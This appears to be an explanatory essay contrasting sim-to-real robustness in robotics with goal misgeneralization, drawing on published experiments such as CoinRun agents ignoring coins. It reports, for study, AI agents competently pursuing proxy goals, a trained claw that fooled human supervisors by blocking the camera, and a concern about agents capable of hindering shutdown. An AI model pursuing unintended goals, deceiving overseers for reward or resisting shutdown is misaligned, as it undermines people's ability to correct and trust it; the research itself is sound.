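# Why robustness in sim-to-real transfer does not solve goal misgeneralization

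## Two ways a trained agent can fail in a new setting

Many robots learn skills in simulation, and engineers then have to make those skills work on real hardware. Roboticists call this step sim-to-real transfer. Goal misgeneralization is a different problem, studied in AI alignment, the field concerned with AI systems that pursue unintended goals. It occurs when a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for something other than what its designers wanted. Both problems arise when a trained system leaves the conditions of its training, so people can easily mistake success at sim-to-real transfer for evidence about an agent's goal.

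### Policies, rewards and the reality gap

A policy is the learned rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. For a walking robot the observations might be joint angles and camera images, and the actions are motor commands. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training such a policy, a reward function assigns a number to each step, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that the total rises. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, write the total that a policy π can expect in an environment M as

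$$J_M(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here s is the state of the robot and its surroundings at step t, a is the policy's action, R is the reward function, and γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over possible runs.

The training distribution is the set of situations an agent meets in training and how often each occurs. A distribution shift is a difference between that distribution and the one the agent meets in use.

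The move from simulation to reality is a distribution shift that engineers accept deliberately. Training in simulation is safe and costs less than training on hardware, and current simulators can run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors. But no simulator matches reality perfectly. Real robot limbs bend under load, a draining battery weakens the motors, and contact between surfaces is far more complex than the simplified models that keep a simulator fast. Aljalbout and colleagues call the difference between the two environments the reality gap. A policy can score well in simulation by exploiting errors in the simulated physics, then fail on hardware. They measure the resulting loss as a performance gap, |J<sub>sim</sub>(π) − J<sub>real</sub>(π)|, which compares what one policy earns in each environment. Engineers can shrink this gap without a perfect simulator, because a policy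 that tolerates the differences will still transfer. Domain randomization is one way to build that tolerance. It trains the policy on many simulated variants, with parameters such as friction or lighting drawn at random. Sim-to-real transfer has had many successes, including four-legged robots that cross difficult terrain, arms that assemble parts, and racing drones that have beaten human champions.

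Aljalbout and colleagues define the reality gap mainly with one term for how the world moves and another for what the sensors return. They keep the reward function R the same in simulation and on the real robot. This is reasonable if people know which task they set, but it means that a fall in J on the real robot looks the same whatever caused it.

### A dropped parcel and a misdelivered one

Suppose engineers train a delivery robot in a simulated warehouse and reward it only when a parcel reaches the address on its label. They then deploy it in a real building. Its wheels slip on a polished floor, the robot lurches and the parcel falls. This is a capability failure, because the policy can no longer act competently in the new setting.

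Now suppose the robot copes with the floor, steers around people, and keeps the parcel undamaged, but leaves it at the loading bay by the east door when the label names an office upstairs. This failure is goal misgeneralization. In every simulated run the label named the east bay, so following the label and going to the east bay earned the same reward, and training produced a policy that goes to the east bay.

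The agent is rewarded for delivering parcels to the labelled address, which is the intended goal. Delivering to the east bay is a proxy goal, one that leads to nearly the same behaviour in training but different behaviour in some new situations. A parcel for the upstairs office creates a distinguishing situation, where an agent pursuing the proxy goal takes the parcel to the east bay and does badly on the intended goal.

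*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in one agent. The agent moves through a simulated 3D world full of obstacles and earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which changes each episode. During training, a scripted bot visited the spheres correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they left its view alone but replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed the new bot skilfully around the obstacles and took repeated penalties, even though it could observe its past reward. It scored well below zero, while an agent that stood still or wandered at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

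Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) argue in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an incompetent agent risks causing accidents, whereas an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states. When the agent is delivering parcels, the difference is slight, and dropping a vase may well be worse than misdelivering it. But their argument is about how bad outcomes can get, and a more capable agent has more ways to cause bad ones.

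Both groups have tried to define the failure exactly. Langosco and colleagues require that reward in the new setting is low and that the behaviour still looks goal-directed. They test the second condition by comparing two probabilities for an observed course of behaviour τ. The first, p<sub>agt</sub>(τ), is the probability that an agent pursuing some reward function would produce τ, averaged over candidate reward functions. The second, p<sub>dev</sub>(τ), is the probability that a "device", a fixed rule with no objective, would produce τ, averaged over candidate rules. Goal misgeneralization requires p<sub>agt</sub>(τ) > p<sub>dev</sub>(τ) on average. They concede that sensible starting weights for the candidate objectives are hard to choose, and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments.

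Shah and colleagues offer a looser definition that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. They add that the system must be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would make it perform the task well. This condition changes how some misdeliveries are classified. If the robot's camera cannot make out labels under the new building's lights, and no small adjustment would help, the robot could not deliver correctly whatever its goal, so its trip to the east bay counts as a capability failure.

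The two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds that, in real settings, a wrong goal may often lead to a capability failure too. For example, a robot that heads for an east door in a building without one will probably get stuck in a corner, and an observer would see that it was stuck but not that it had the wrong goal.

### Robustness on two axes

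Engineers usually treat robustness as one quantity, the share of its score that a system keeps when the setting changes. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019), a short note on a discussion site for alignment researchers, proposes two axes instead. The "capabilities" axis measures how well the system's capabilities carry over to the new setting, and the "alignment" axis measures how well its goal does. The robot that drops the parcel is low on capabilities, while the robot that misdelivers it is high on capabilities but low on alignment. If both receive zero reward for the trip, a single score cannot distinguish these failures.

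More robustness is always better when it is measured on a single scale, but not necessarily when the robustness of an agent's capabilities and of its goal are measured separately. Mikulik argues that robust capabilities are good only insofar as a robust goal matches them, and that people might prefer some systems to become totally confused in a new situation rather than competently pursue the wrong objective. He is worried about agents capable enough to hinder an attempt to shut them down, which a confused agent could not do.

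*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes how extra robustness could do harm. It considers a policy that plans with two learned models, one that predicts where each action leads and one that scores the predicted outcomes. Better predictions should reduce capability failures, but if the scoring model has a systematic bias, they also make the policy more effective at reaching outcomes that nobody wanted. Measures that normally improve generalization may then be useless or harmful, as in the warehouse, where better wheel control means that more parcels arrive safely at the wrong door.

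Mikulik admits that neither axis has an obvious measure. William_S, a reader of the note, suggested measuring capability by inferring a reward function from the system's behaviour in the new setting, then counting the training steps a fresh system needs to do equally well on that function. This depends on recovering a reward function from behaviour, but several different reward functions can fit the same behaviour, as Langosco and colleagues point out in another context. Goals are also hard to measure when capability is low, since it is difficult to tell where a robot lying on its side was heading.

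### How this relates to "inner alignment"

The two-axis picture came out of work on an earlier paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). In it, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues discuss learned systems that search through possible plans or outputs for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. They call such a system a mesa-optimizer. Inner alignment, as they define it, is the problem of closing the gap between the training objective and the objective used in this internal search.

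Hubinger and colleagues describe the danger of a system whose "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not", and illustrate it with an agent rewarded for reaching a door in a maze. Every door in training is red, so reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate reliably to the red objects.

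That description fits many systems with no internal search, and some people came to use "inner alignment" for all of them. To separate the two uses, Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, called the broad problem "objective robustness" and kept "inner alignment" for the part that concerns mesa-optimizers. Langosco and colleagues first used "objective robustness failure", then adopted "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues, partly to avoid confusion with faults in the reward.

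An observer can therefore identify goal misgeneralization without looking inside the system. Shah and colleagues define a system's behaviour as consistent with a goal if an observer can view the system as performing that task well. The system need not represent the goal internally or desire to reach it. The parcel robot might have no map or plan, only learned reactions that turn it towards the east door from wherever it starts. Saying that its goal is to reach the east bay is then a compact way of predicting where it will end up. Under this definition, the concept also depends less on open questions about what happens inside neural networks.

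Some researchers doubt that goal and capability are worth separating so firmly. One commenter on Hubinger's post expects performance to rise smoothly with more computation, data and model capacity, with no clear divide between the two kinds of robustness. The sphere-following agent is evidence that a system can remain capable in a new setting while pursuing the wrong goal, but it doesn't show how often this will happen as systems grow.

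### A right reward and a wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization also differs from reward misspecification, a more familiar problem. Ngo and colleagues call a reward function misspecified to the extent that its rewards don't match what its designer prefers. In one case they describe, human supervisors rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping, so the supervisors rewarded it by mistake.

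Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from a misspecified reward by checking how the system scores on the training reward. When the reward is misspecified, the system behaves badly but scores well, as the claw did with its trick. A system whose goal has misgeneralized scores badly because it is pursuing something that earns no reward, as when the parcel robot leaves an upstairs parcel at the east door.

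The remedies differ too. If the engineers had rewarded the robot for each scan of a parcel at a doorway, and it had learned to carry one parcel back and forth past the scanner, they could fix the reward. But the reward in the warehouse was already correct in every run. The problem was that the training runs included no parcels for any other address.

The test works best when the reward is a program, as it usually is in simulated robotics, because anyone can compute what reward the program would give in a situation that never came up. When people give the reward by judging behaviour, it is less definite how they would have judged cases they never saw, so the line between the two kinds of failure is less clear. The discussion that follows assumes that the training reward is correct, so the intended goal is whatever it rewards.

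### The mistaken inference

Goal misgeneralization has moved from specialist notes into documents that governments read. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), draws on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations. It lists goal misgeneralization and goal misspecification among the ways a model can become misaligned, and gives the example of a game-playing agent that ignored a coin and went to where the coin used to be. The topic appears in a discussion of whether people could lose control of AI systems. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree widely about how likely that is, and that some consider it implausible.

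Robotics researchers have had much success at keeping policies working after a shift. Langosco and colleagues count sim-to-real transfer among the main lines of research on generalization in reinforcement learning, but they add that earlier work on performance in unfamiliar conditions had largely failed to separate goal failures from capability failures. A reader who does not separate them can easily make the mistake of concluding that a policy has the right goal because it still works after the shift.

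Engineers training a warehouse robot might randomize floor friction, parcel weight and lighting in simulation, then find that the robot delivers nearly every parcel in several real buildings. This would be good evidence that its skills transfer. But if every test parcel was bound for the east bay, the tests can't show whether the robot follows labels or always heads for the east bay, because both would produce the same results. The robot's competence isn't evidence against the proxy goal of reaching the east bay, either. Langosco and colleagues list training varied enough to produce robust capabilities as a prerequisite for goal misgeneralization, since a policy without those capabilities would break down in a new building. To learn which goal the robot has, the engineers would have to test it with a parcel labelled for a different destination.

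## How robots are trained to cope with the move from simulation to reality

Engineers can prepare a warehouse robot trained in simulation for a real building by making the simulator match the building more closely, or by training a policy that tolerates the remaining differences. Most projects do both. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend first reducing the gap as far as possible, then choosing training methods that cope with the remaining gap, testing on the real robot, and adjusting the simulator before training again.

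### What differs and what stays the same

Aljalbout and colleagues split most of the reality gap into a dynamics gap and a perception gap:

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim M_{\text{real}}}\left[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\right]$$

$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim S_{\text{real}}}\left[D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right]$$

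T gives the probability of each next state after action a in state s. O gives the probability of each sensor reading in state s, and D is some measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Both averages are over situations in the real environment, so an error in the simulated physics counts only to the extent that the real robot reaches states where it matters; an error about ice, for example, doesn't count if the robot never leaves the warehouse.

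Motors and communication also differ between simulation and reality. A simulated motor usually delivers the commanded torque immediately, while a real motor lags, and closed firmware may filter the command before it reaches the motor. Messages that arrive instantly in simulation can arrive late on a real robot, or not at all.

The performance gap compares a policy's expected total reward, J, in simulation and in reality, using the same reward function R for both. The formalism therefore has symbols for every way the simulation can misrepresent the real world, but none for a policy that has learned to pursue something other than R.

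In practice, the rewards sometimes differ between simulation and reality. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a simulated reward, or the rule that ends a simulated run, may use information that no sensor on the real robot provides, such as the exact moment of a collision. This causes the most trouble for controllers that use the reward while they operate. Engineers also add reward terms purely to help transfer, typically penalties for large or jerky actions. These changes affect how people score the task or how smoothly the robot moves, but they do not change the task.

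### Domain randomization

Domain randomization needs a simulator with adjustable settings and a range for each setting. At the start of each run, the training program draws a value from every range, and the policy practises in the environment that results. Training looks for the policy with the best average score:

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\lambda\sim P}\left[J_{M_\lambda}(\pi)\right]$$

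Here λ is the list of settings, P is the distribution from which the program draws them, and M<sub>λ</sub> is the simulated environment with those settings. Training produces a single policy that copes with the whole range. Engineers hope the policy will then respond to the real world as it would to another simulated variant.

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, popularized the method for robot vision. They trained a network to locate an object on a table from one webcam image. The training images came from a simple renderer, and they did not try to make them realistic. For each image, they gave every surface a random colour, gradient or checker pattern, changed the lighting, shifted the camera by a few centimetres, and put up to ten other objects on the table. Every image was labelled with the object's true coordinates. This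 was supervised learning, so the network had no reward and chose no actions.

The researchers then took 480 real images of eight geometric objects. The networks located the objects with an average error of about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using two of the most accurate networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts on cluttered tables.

Tobin and colleagues also removed parts of the randomization to see which ones mattered. Accuracy fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 different textures. When they left the other objects out of the training scenes, the average error on real tables with several objects rose from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm, even though the textures and lighting still varied. The network was much less robust to clutter it had never seen than to the things that varied in training.

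Varying every simulation setting as widely as possible can make a policy over-cautious. A standard randomized policy doesn't receive the current friction as an input, so it has to behave tolerably across the whole range. For example, a warehouse robot that must allow for ice will also brake early on carpet.

*Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (Sobanbabu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared policies trained with ordinary and wider ranges on a humanoid and on a four-legged robot carrying a 4.7 kg load, about a third of its weight. The wider ranges gave worse results on four of five real tasks. The error was 75% higher on a forward jump and 40% higher on a turning jump, but only 6% and 10% higher on two tests of walking at a commanded velocity. On the fifth task, in which the four-legged robot had to tilt its body on command, the wider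 ranges cut the error by 15%.

### Letting the ranges grow

Choosing the ranges by hand takes a lot of trial and error, especially when there are many settings. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) replaced this work with an algorithm they call automatic domain randomization.

Each setting has a lower and an upper limit. At first both limits equal a value calibrated on the real robot, so the policy practises in just one environment. The algorithm then repeats the following steps:

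1. It picks a setting at random, fixes it at one of its two limits, and draws the other settings from their current ranges.
2. It runs the policy there and records how many goals the policy reaches.
3. Once it has enough results for that limit, it averages them. If the average is above an upper threshold, it moves the limit outwards by a fixed step. If the average is below a lower threshold, it pulls the limit back in.

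The ranges widen only as fast as the policy's performance allows. The output is a trained policy and the ranges over which it performs well.

Akkaya and colleagues used the method to train a five-fingered robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. The policy gained roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months, using 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. It could then solve a cube with the real hand without having trained on that hand.

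The researchers believe memory was important. Their policy was a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. They expected that if the environments were too varied for the network to memorize a solution to each, it would learn to work out during a run how its current environment behaves. They report clear signs that the trained policy does this.

Even with the algorithm, the researchers needed an accurate simulator. They recorded how the real fingers moved and changed the simulated hand to match, adding tendons and pulleys because the end joints of a real finger do not bend together as the old model assumed. These changes improved performance significantly. The algorithm can widen the ranges of only those settings that people have given it, so somebody still has to think of what might differ between simulation and reality.

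### Measuring the real robot

System identification starts from recordings of the real robot and produces estimates of its physical properties. In its basic form, it looks for the parameters θ that make the simulator's predictions fit the recordings best:

$$\hat{\theta}=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_t\left\|x_{t+1}-f(x_t,u_t;\theta)\right\|^2$$

Here x<sub>t</sub> is the recorded state at step t, u<sub>t</sub> is the command the robot received, and f is the simulator's prediction of the next state. Engineers put the estimates into the simulator and train the policy there.

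Sobanbabu and colleagues estimated the mass, centre of mass and inertia of a robot's body, along with how far its motors fall short of the commanded torque. They simulated many candidate values in parallel and kept refining those that best reproduced the robot's real movements. The method needs no torque sensors and works for legged robots, whose feet constantly make and break contact with the ground.

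A recording can only help estimate properties that affect the recorded movement. After the first round of measurement, the error on the body-tilting task fell by only 4%, probably because the properties that matter for tilting had not affected the recorded movements. The researchers then searched for sequences of commands that would make the next recordings as informative as possible. With estimates from these recordings, the error was lower than the ordinary policy's by 27% on tilting, 52% on the forward jump and 63% on the turning jump.

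*How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) compares measurement with randomization on a simulated pendulum, using a second simulator with unknown mass and length in place of a real pendulum. A policy trained on a wrong guess about these values scored −771 on the second simulator, where higher is better. Estimating them from ten recorded runs raised the score to −344. Randomizing over every plausible mass and length, without any recordings, gave −749, even though that range included the true values. Once any recordings were available, widening the ranges around the estimate made the policy worse.

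This was an easy case for measurement, because the right values made the simulator exactly correct. Rizvi and Tomar acknowledge this and add that policies trained on the widest ranges may have needed more training. With a real robot, the simulator's equations may leave something out. If the simulator treats a flexible limb as rigid, no choice of mass will make it bend. Engineers can then train a second model to correct the simulator's predictions, or use randomization to cover part of what they cannot measure.

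### Adapting while the robot runs

A floor that is dry in the morning may be wet by the afternoon, so a single measurement may soon be out of date. Rapid motor adaptation lets the robot adjust as it goes. As Aljalbout and colleagues describe it, training uses facts about the simulated environment that a real robot could not observe directly, such as its exact friction. Another network, called an encoder, learns to infer a compact summary of the environment's dynamics, which the policy receives as an extra input. The real robot has to infer this summary from what it has recently sensed and done. For instance, if the wheels turn further than the robot travels, the floor is probably slippery and the policy can slow the robot down.

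In *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025), Iannotta, Yang and colleagues tested several policies of this general kind on a real robot arm that pushed a box to a target. They trained each type three times and tested each resulting policy in 60 attempts on the real arm, with different boxes and surfaces. Plain randomization succeeded 93% of the time in simulation and 69% on the real arm. The most consistent adaptive version, whose summary was also trained to help predict the next state, succeeded 99% of the time in simulation and 78% on the real arm. When the researchers also shifted the weight inside the boxes, success on the real arm fell to 32% for plain randomization and 48% for the adaptive version.

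Adaptation can fail if the summary is wrong. In the harder version of the task, a policy that received direct estimates of the physical parameters earned less reward than one trained with plain randomization. The start of a run is especially difficult because the robot has to act before it has much to base an estimate on. Iannotta and colleagues suggest this is why estimates based on longer stretches of experience often did slightly worse in their separate pendulum experiments.

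### Training against an adversary

Random draws may seldom produce the combination of disturbances that would topple a robot. Pinto and colleagues proposed robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which trains a second agent to find such disturbances. While the first agent learns the task, the second learns to destabilize it in the same simulator. Engineers provide the simulator and decide which disturbances the adversary may apply, and they get a policy trained against an opponent that kept targeting its weaknesses.

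For the Rubik's cube hand, Akkaya and colleagues generated disturbances with random networks, which was simpler than training an adversary. The disturbances were meant to cover physical effects that their simulator lacked.

Training against an adversary protects the policy only from disturbances that the adversary can apply. An adversary that can only shove the warehouse robot will never change the address on a parcel, even if it becomes very good at making the robot fall. If the adversary is too strong, the policy may become over-cautious, as it does when the randomized ranges are too wide.

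### A recent result with a robot hand

Current systems often combine these methods. In *AdaDexTrack*, Adalibieke, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm and hand to carry out object movements that another model had generated from written descriptions. They measured the stiffness and damping of the real joints, then trained with small random variations in the robot and large ones in the objects. A learned component that they call a modulator corrects the movement as it happens.

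On the real robot, without further training, the system scored 52% on movements it had not trained on and 37% on movements with unfamiliar objects. Without the modulator, it scored 27% and 22%. The scores are the average share of each movement during which the hand and object stayed within set distances and angles of their targets, not the share of tasks completed. In simulation, on larger test sets, the full system scored 78% and 54%.

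The researchers also put high-friction tape on the fingertips and objects, and left out symmetrical objects because their camera system could not measure how far these had rotated. Sim-to-real transfer is still difficult for skilful handling of objects, even though the same general methods have worked very well for walking and drone racing.

### How the robot receives its goal

None of these methods determines what the robot should do. In many of the systems described here, people supply that separately, as an input that specifies which outcome the policy should produce. For a warehouse robot, the equivalent input is the label on the parcel.

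For the Rubik's cube, the policy's inputs included the target orientation of the cube and the target angles of its faces. Training rewarded the policy for bringing the cube closer to the target, with a bonus for reaching it and a penalty for dropping the cube. The policy did not have to learn to solve the puzzle, because a standard solver program computed the moves and supplied each one as the next target.

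The training targets were random but partly depended on the state of the cube. If the cube's faces were aligned, half of the targets were a quarter turn of the top face in either direction, and the other half were a new orientation for the whole cube. If the faces were out of line, the target included straightening them. The cube's state alone still didn't determine which way to turn it, so the policy had to use the target input. In a simpler task with a solid block, the researchers drew a new random orientation each time the hand reached the previous one.

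Legged robots often receive velocity commands. Sobanbabu and colleagues relied on this when they collected their recordings, since they could choose the most informative sequence of commands and expect the policy to follow it. Their jumping tasks were less flexible, with the distance fixed at 0.85 m and the angle at 135 degrees.

In the system by Adalibieke and colleagues, the policy receives target poses for the hand and the object, for the current step and several later ones. The goal and the scene are closely linked because the object always starts near the first pose in the target movement. The modulator, a learned component, makes small changes to this goal input before the policy receives it, within limits that keep it close to the original.

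The box-pushing task of Iannotta and colleagues has no goal input. Their policy observes only the positions of the tool and the box, the angle of the box, and its own last command. The reward depends on the distance from the box to a target, but the researchers do not list the target among the things they randomized. The policy apparently had to learn one fixed destination, as the warehouse robot did when every label named the east bay.

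Tobin and colleagues used learning for even less of the task. They trained a separate network for each object, so people chose the object by choosing the network. Ordinary planning software then moved the arm through a prescribed grasp.

Training setups differ in how well they test whether a policy follows its instructions. If the commanded velocity varies independently of everything else, a policy that ignores it will score badly in training. But a policy can earn full reward without using the instruction if the goal never changes or can be inferred from the scene. Varying the friction does not change this, so a robot that reliably follows commands may do so more because its training commands varied than because the physics was randomized.

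### Exploiting the simulator

Training raises the simulated score by any means the simulator allows, including exploiting its mistakes. Roboticists treat this simulator exploitation as part of the sim-to-real problem, but it doesn't fit neatly into either of the two failures.

Suppose an error in the simulated contact physics makes the warehouse robot speed up whenever it scrapes along a wall. A policy that learns to do this will deliver parcels to the right address sooner than one that drives normally. In a real building, scraping slows the robot down or leaves it stuck. Simulated people can cause a similar problem because they are usually simplified agents with preset movements. If they always step aside, the robot can learn to drive straight at them.

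The robot that gets stuck against a wall has a capability failure, because it can no longer deliver the parcel. Unlike ordinary driving, which was sound until the robot met a polished floor, gaining speed from the walls always depended on physics that no real building has. Making the robot better at coping with small disturbances would not help much if it still tried to use the walls this way.

The behaviour can also resemble goal misgeneralization. The robot may steer competently towards the nearest wall, and an observer might reasonably conclude that its goal is to reach walls. In training, however, the wall was only a means of reaching the labelled address faster. If the real robot leaves the wall after finding that it gains no speed there and continues to the right office, it has kept its goal and only its method has failed. If it stays at the wall, a failure of method is hard to distinguish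 from goal misgeneralization.

This failure also resembles reward misspecification, because the policy earns a high training score in a way nobody wanted. However, it was correct to reward correctly delivered parcels, and the mistake was in the simulated physics. Engineers can correct the contact model or randomize its settings so that the trick works only some of the time. Randomization will not remove the trick if every variant contains the same error.

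### How roboticists measure transfer

Engineers can evaluate a simulator by checking whether it ranks policies correctly. The sim-to-real correlation coefficient, which Kadian and colleagues introduced, is the Pearson correlation between a set of policies' simulated and real scores. When it is near 1, policies that do better in simulation also tend to do better on the robot, so engineers can compare designs without testing each one on hardware. If it is near 0, the simulator is little use for such comparisons, even if the policies it produces work well. Engineers can also replay a real robot's recorded commands in the simulator and measure how far the simulated robot strays from the real one's path.

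Researchers most often evaluate transfer by success rate, the share of attempts that complete the task. They also use cumulative reward, the total reward over a run, which gives credit for partial progress and speed. The two measures can rank policies differently. In the easier version of the box-pushing task, the policy with the highest success rate earned less reward than another policy, which finished its successful runs sooner and left the box closer to the target when it failed.

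Some researchers add task-specific measures, such as the time a robot takes to reach its destination or the final distance between an object and its target. These can help show how a policy fails, but they make results harder to compare across tasks.

Aljalbout and colleagues write that a high real-world success rate often indicates that the key skills have transferred. They add that two policies with the same rate may differ greatly in robustness, and that success rates "do not reveal where or why the transfer might have failed". For example, dropping a parcel and delivering it to the wrong place lower a delivery robot's success rate by the same amount.

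## How an agent learns the wrong goal from a correct reward

The warehouse robot that takes every parcel to the east bay is invented, but Langosco and colleagues produced the same failure in trained agents by altering some simple video games. They describe these as the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In every game, the reward was correct and the agent became good at earning it. When the researchers then changed something that had stayed constant during training, the agent skilfully pursued the wrong goal.

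### The coin at the end of the level

The games come from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style environments in which a program generates the levels. An agent that trains on many levels can't rely on memorized moves, so it has to learn skills that work on levels it has never seen. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with only the pixels on the screen as input.

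In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It receives 10 points for reaching the coin, which ends the run, and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. For the tests, the researchers placed it at random anywhere the agent could reach. The agent still navigated competently to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

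Procgen's level generator works much like domain randomization. It varied the layout and hazards, so the agent learned to cross unfamiliar levels. But it always put the coin at the end of the level, so going for the coin and going right earned the same reward, and training on more of these levels could not teach the agent which one was the goal.

A CoinRun agent can also fail through incompetence. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues give the example of an agent that receives images with altered contrast.

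Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network that has memory, averaging over ten training runs. The agent learned the same wrong goal. They also tested their agent with an invisible coin, and its average reward hardly changed. This suggests that the agent collected visible coins mostly by running into them on its way to the end.

### Moving the coin in a few levels

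Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, varying the share of levels in which the coin was placed randomly. Random placement in just 2% of levels greatly improved goal generalization, and larger shares improved it further.

The researchers counted the two kinds of failure separately. On ordinary training levels, they recorded how often the agent died or got stuck, which is a capability failure. On levels with randomly placed coins, they recorded how often it missed the coin and went to the end. A policy that ignores coins will still hit some by accident, so they also calculated how often such a policy would miss. Even the agent trained only on levels with the coin at the end missed less often than this baseline, so the coin may have had some influence on it. The invisible-coin test suggests that any influence was small.

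A level with the coin in an unusual place is a distinguishing situation. An agent that runs straight to the end usually earns nothing there, so training favours agents that go to the coin. Shah and colleagues got a similar improvement by placing the training coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level. The agent then collected coins from every part of a level. Training did not have to cover every coin position, as long as reaching the coin often enough required different moves from reaching the end.

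Two per cent is not a general threshold, and later experiments have used rarer situations to distinguish the goals. The remedy also depended on knowing what to vary. Langosco and colleagues knew to vary the coin's position because they had created the problem by keeping it constant.

### Cheese, gems and keys

In a second game, a mouse was in a maze with a piece of cheese. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training but could be anywhere in the tests. The mouse went to the upper right corner and ignored the cheese.

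The researchers also trained separate agents with the cheese placed at random within larger and larger regions around that corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere. However, they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, which surprised the researchers. By then the corner was no longer a perfect proxy, since an agent that went straight there would often have missed the cheese. Unlike with the coin, a little variety in the cheese's position was not enough to prevent this.

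In both games, the agent could have learned to seek either a place or an object. To rule out location, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared at random places in the maze. They then gave it a maze containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 tests, not counting cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem.

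The agent's strong preference for colour over shape is goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted it to seek lines, but not if they wanted it to seek yellow things. The reward was correct in every training maze, but it fit both goals because the only rewarding object was a yellow line. The preference must therefore have come from something other than the reward.

In the last of the four games, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests. Opening a chest used up one key and gave a reward, while collecting a key gave none. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that gathered every key did well. In test mazes, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner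 of the screen, which only showed what it was already carrying.

Collecting keys was a means to the intended goal, and the agent kept collecting them after they had stopped being useful. If scanning labels had always helped a warehouse robot deliver parcels, it could fail in the same way by scanning every label in a new building.

### What the critic learned

All four agents learned through an actor-critic method, which trains two components together. The critic estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its current situation. The actor is the policy, and training adjusts it towards actions that lead to situations where the critic's estimate is high.

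Langosco and colleagues tested whether the critic, which learns to predict reward, had at least learned that the coin mattered. They compared its estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers also measured how strongly each pixel affected the estimate, and found that the wall at the end mattered at least as much as the coin.

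Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. An actor whose proxy goal matched the critic's would have stopped at the wall, where the critic's estimate was highest, or come back to it after passing through. Instead, the agent kept going right and passed through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The critic's proxy was being at the wall, but the actor's was moving right. They call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

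The researchers point out that this kind of mismatch could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the correct values, so engineers could not establish a robot's goal by inspecting its critic alone. The experiment also shows how to choose between two descriptions of a goal. An agent heading for the wall and an agent heading right would have behaved the same way in every earlier test, so the researchers had to build a level where they would behave differently.

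### Why a proxy can win

Goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to produce robust skills. It also requires a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but not in the new setting. Langosco and colleagues consider both conditions easy to meet, because almost every real-world problem calls for varied training and complex environments contain many proxies.

An agent may still learn the right goal when both conditions hold. For example, an agent trained on levels that always had a coin at the end could have learned to seek the coin. When no training situation separates two goals, which one the agent learns depends on the inductive biases of the network and the training algorithm, meaning their tendency to learn some rules more readily than others that fit the same data.

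Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy is easier to learn. A proxy may be easier because it depends on simpler features. Going right in CoinRun, for example, presumably takes less learning than recognizing a small coin anywhere on the screen. A proxy may also be denser, meaning that the agent achieves it more often and gets more practice at it. The agent in the last game needed a key to open each chest, so it had frequent opportunities to learn that keys were worth finding.

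They compare this to human evolution, which selected for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. They also cite earlier work by Singh and colleagues, who found that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy reward. A proxy goal can therefore help an agent while it is learning, which is one reason training can produce one.

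### Telling a wrong goal from a breakdown

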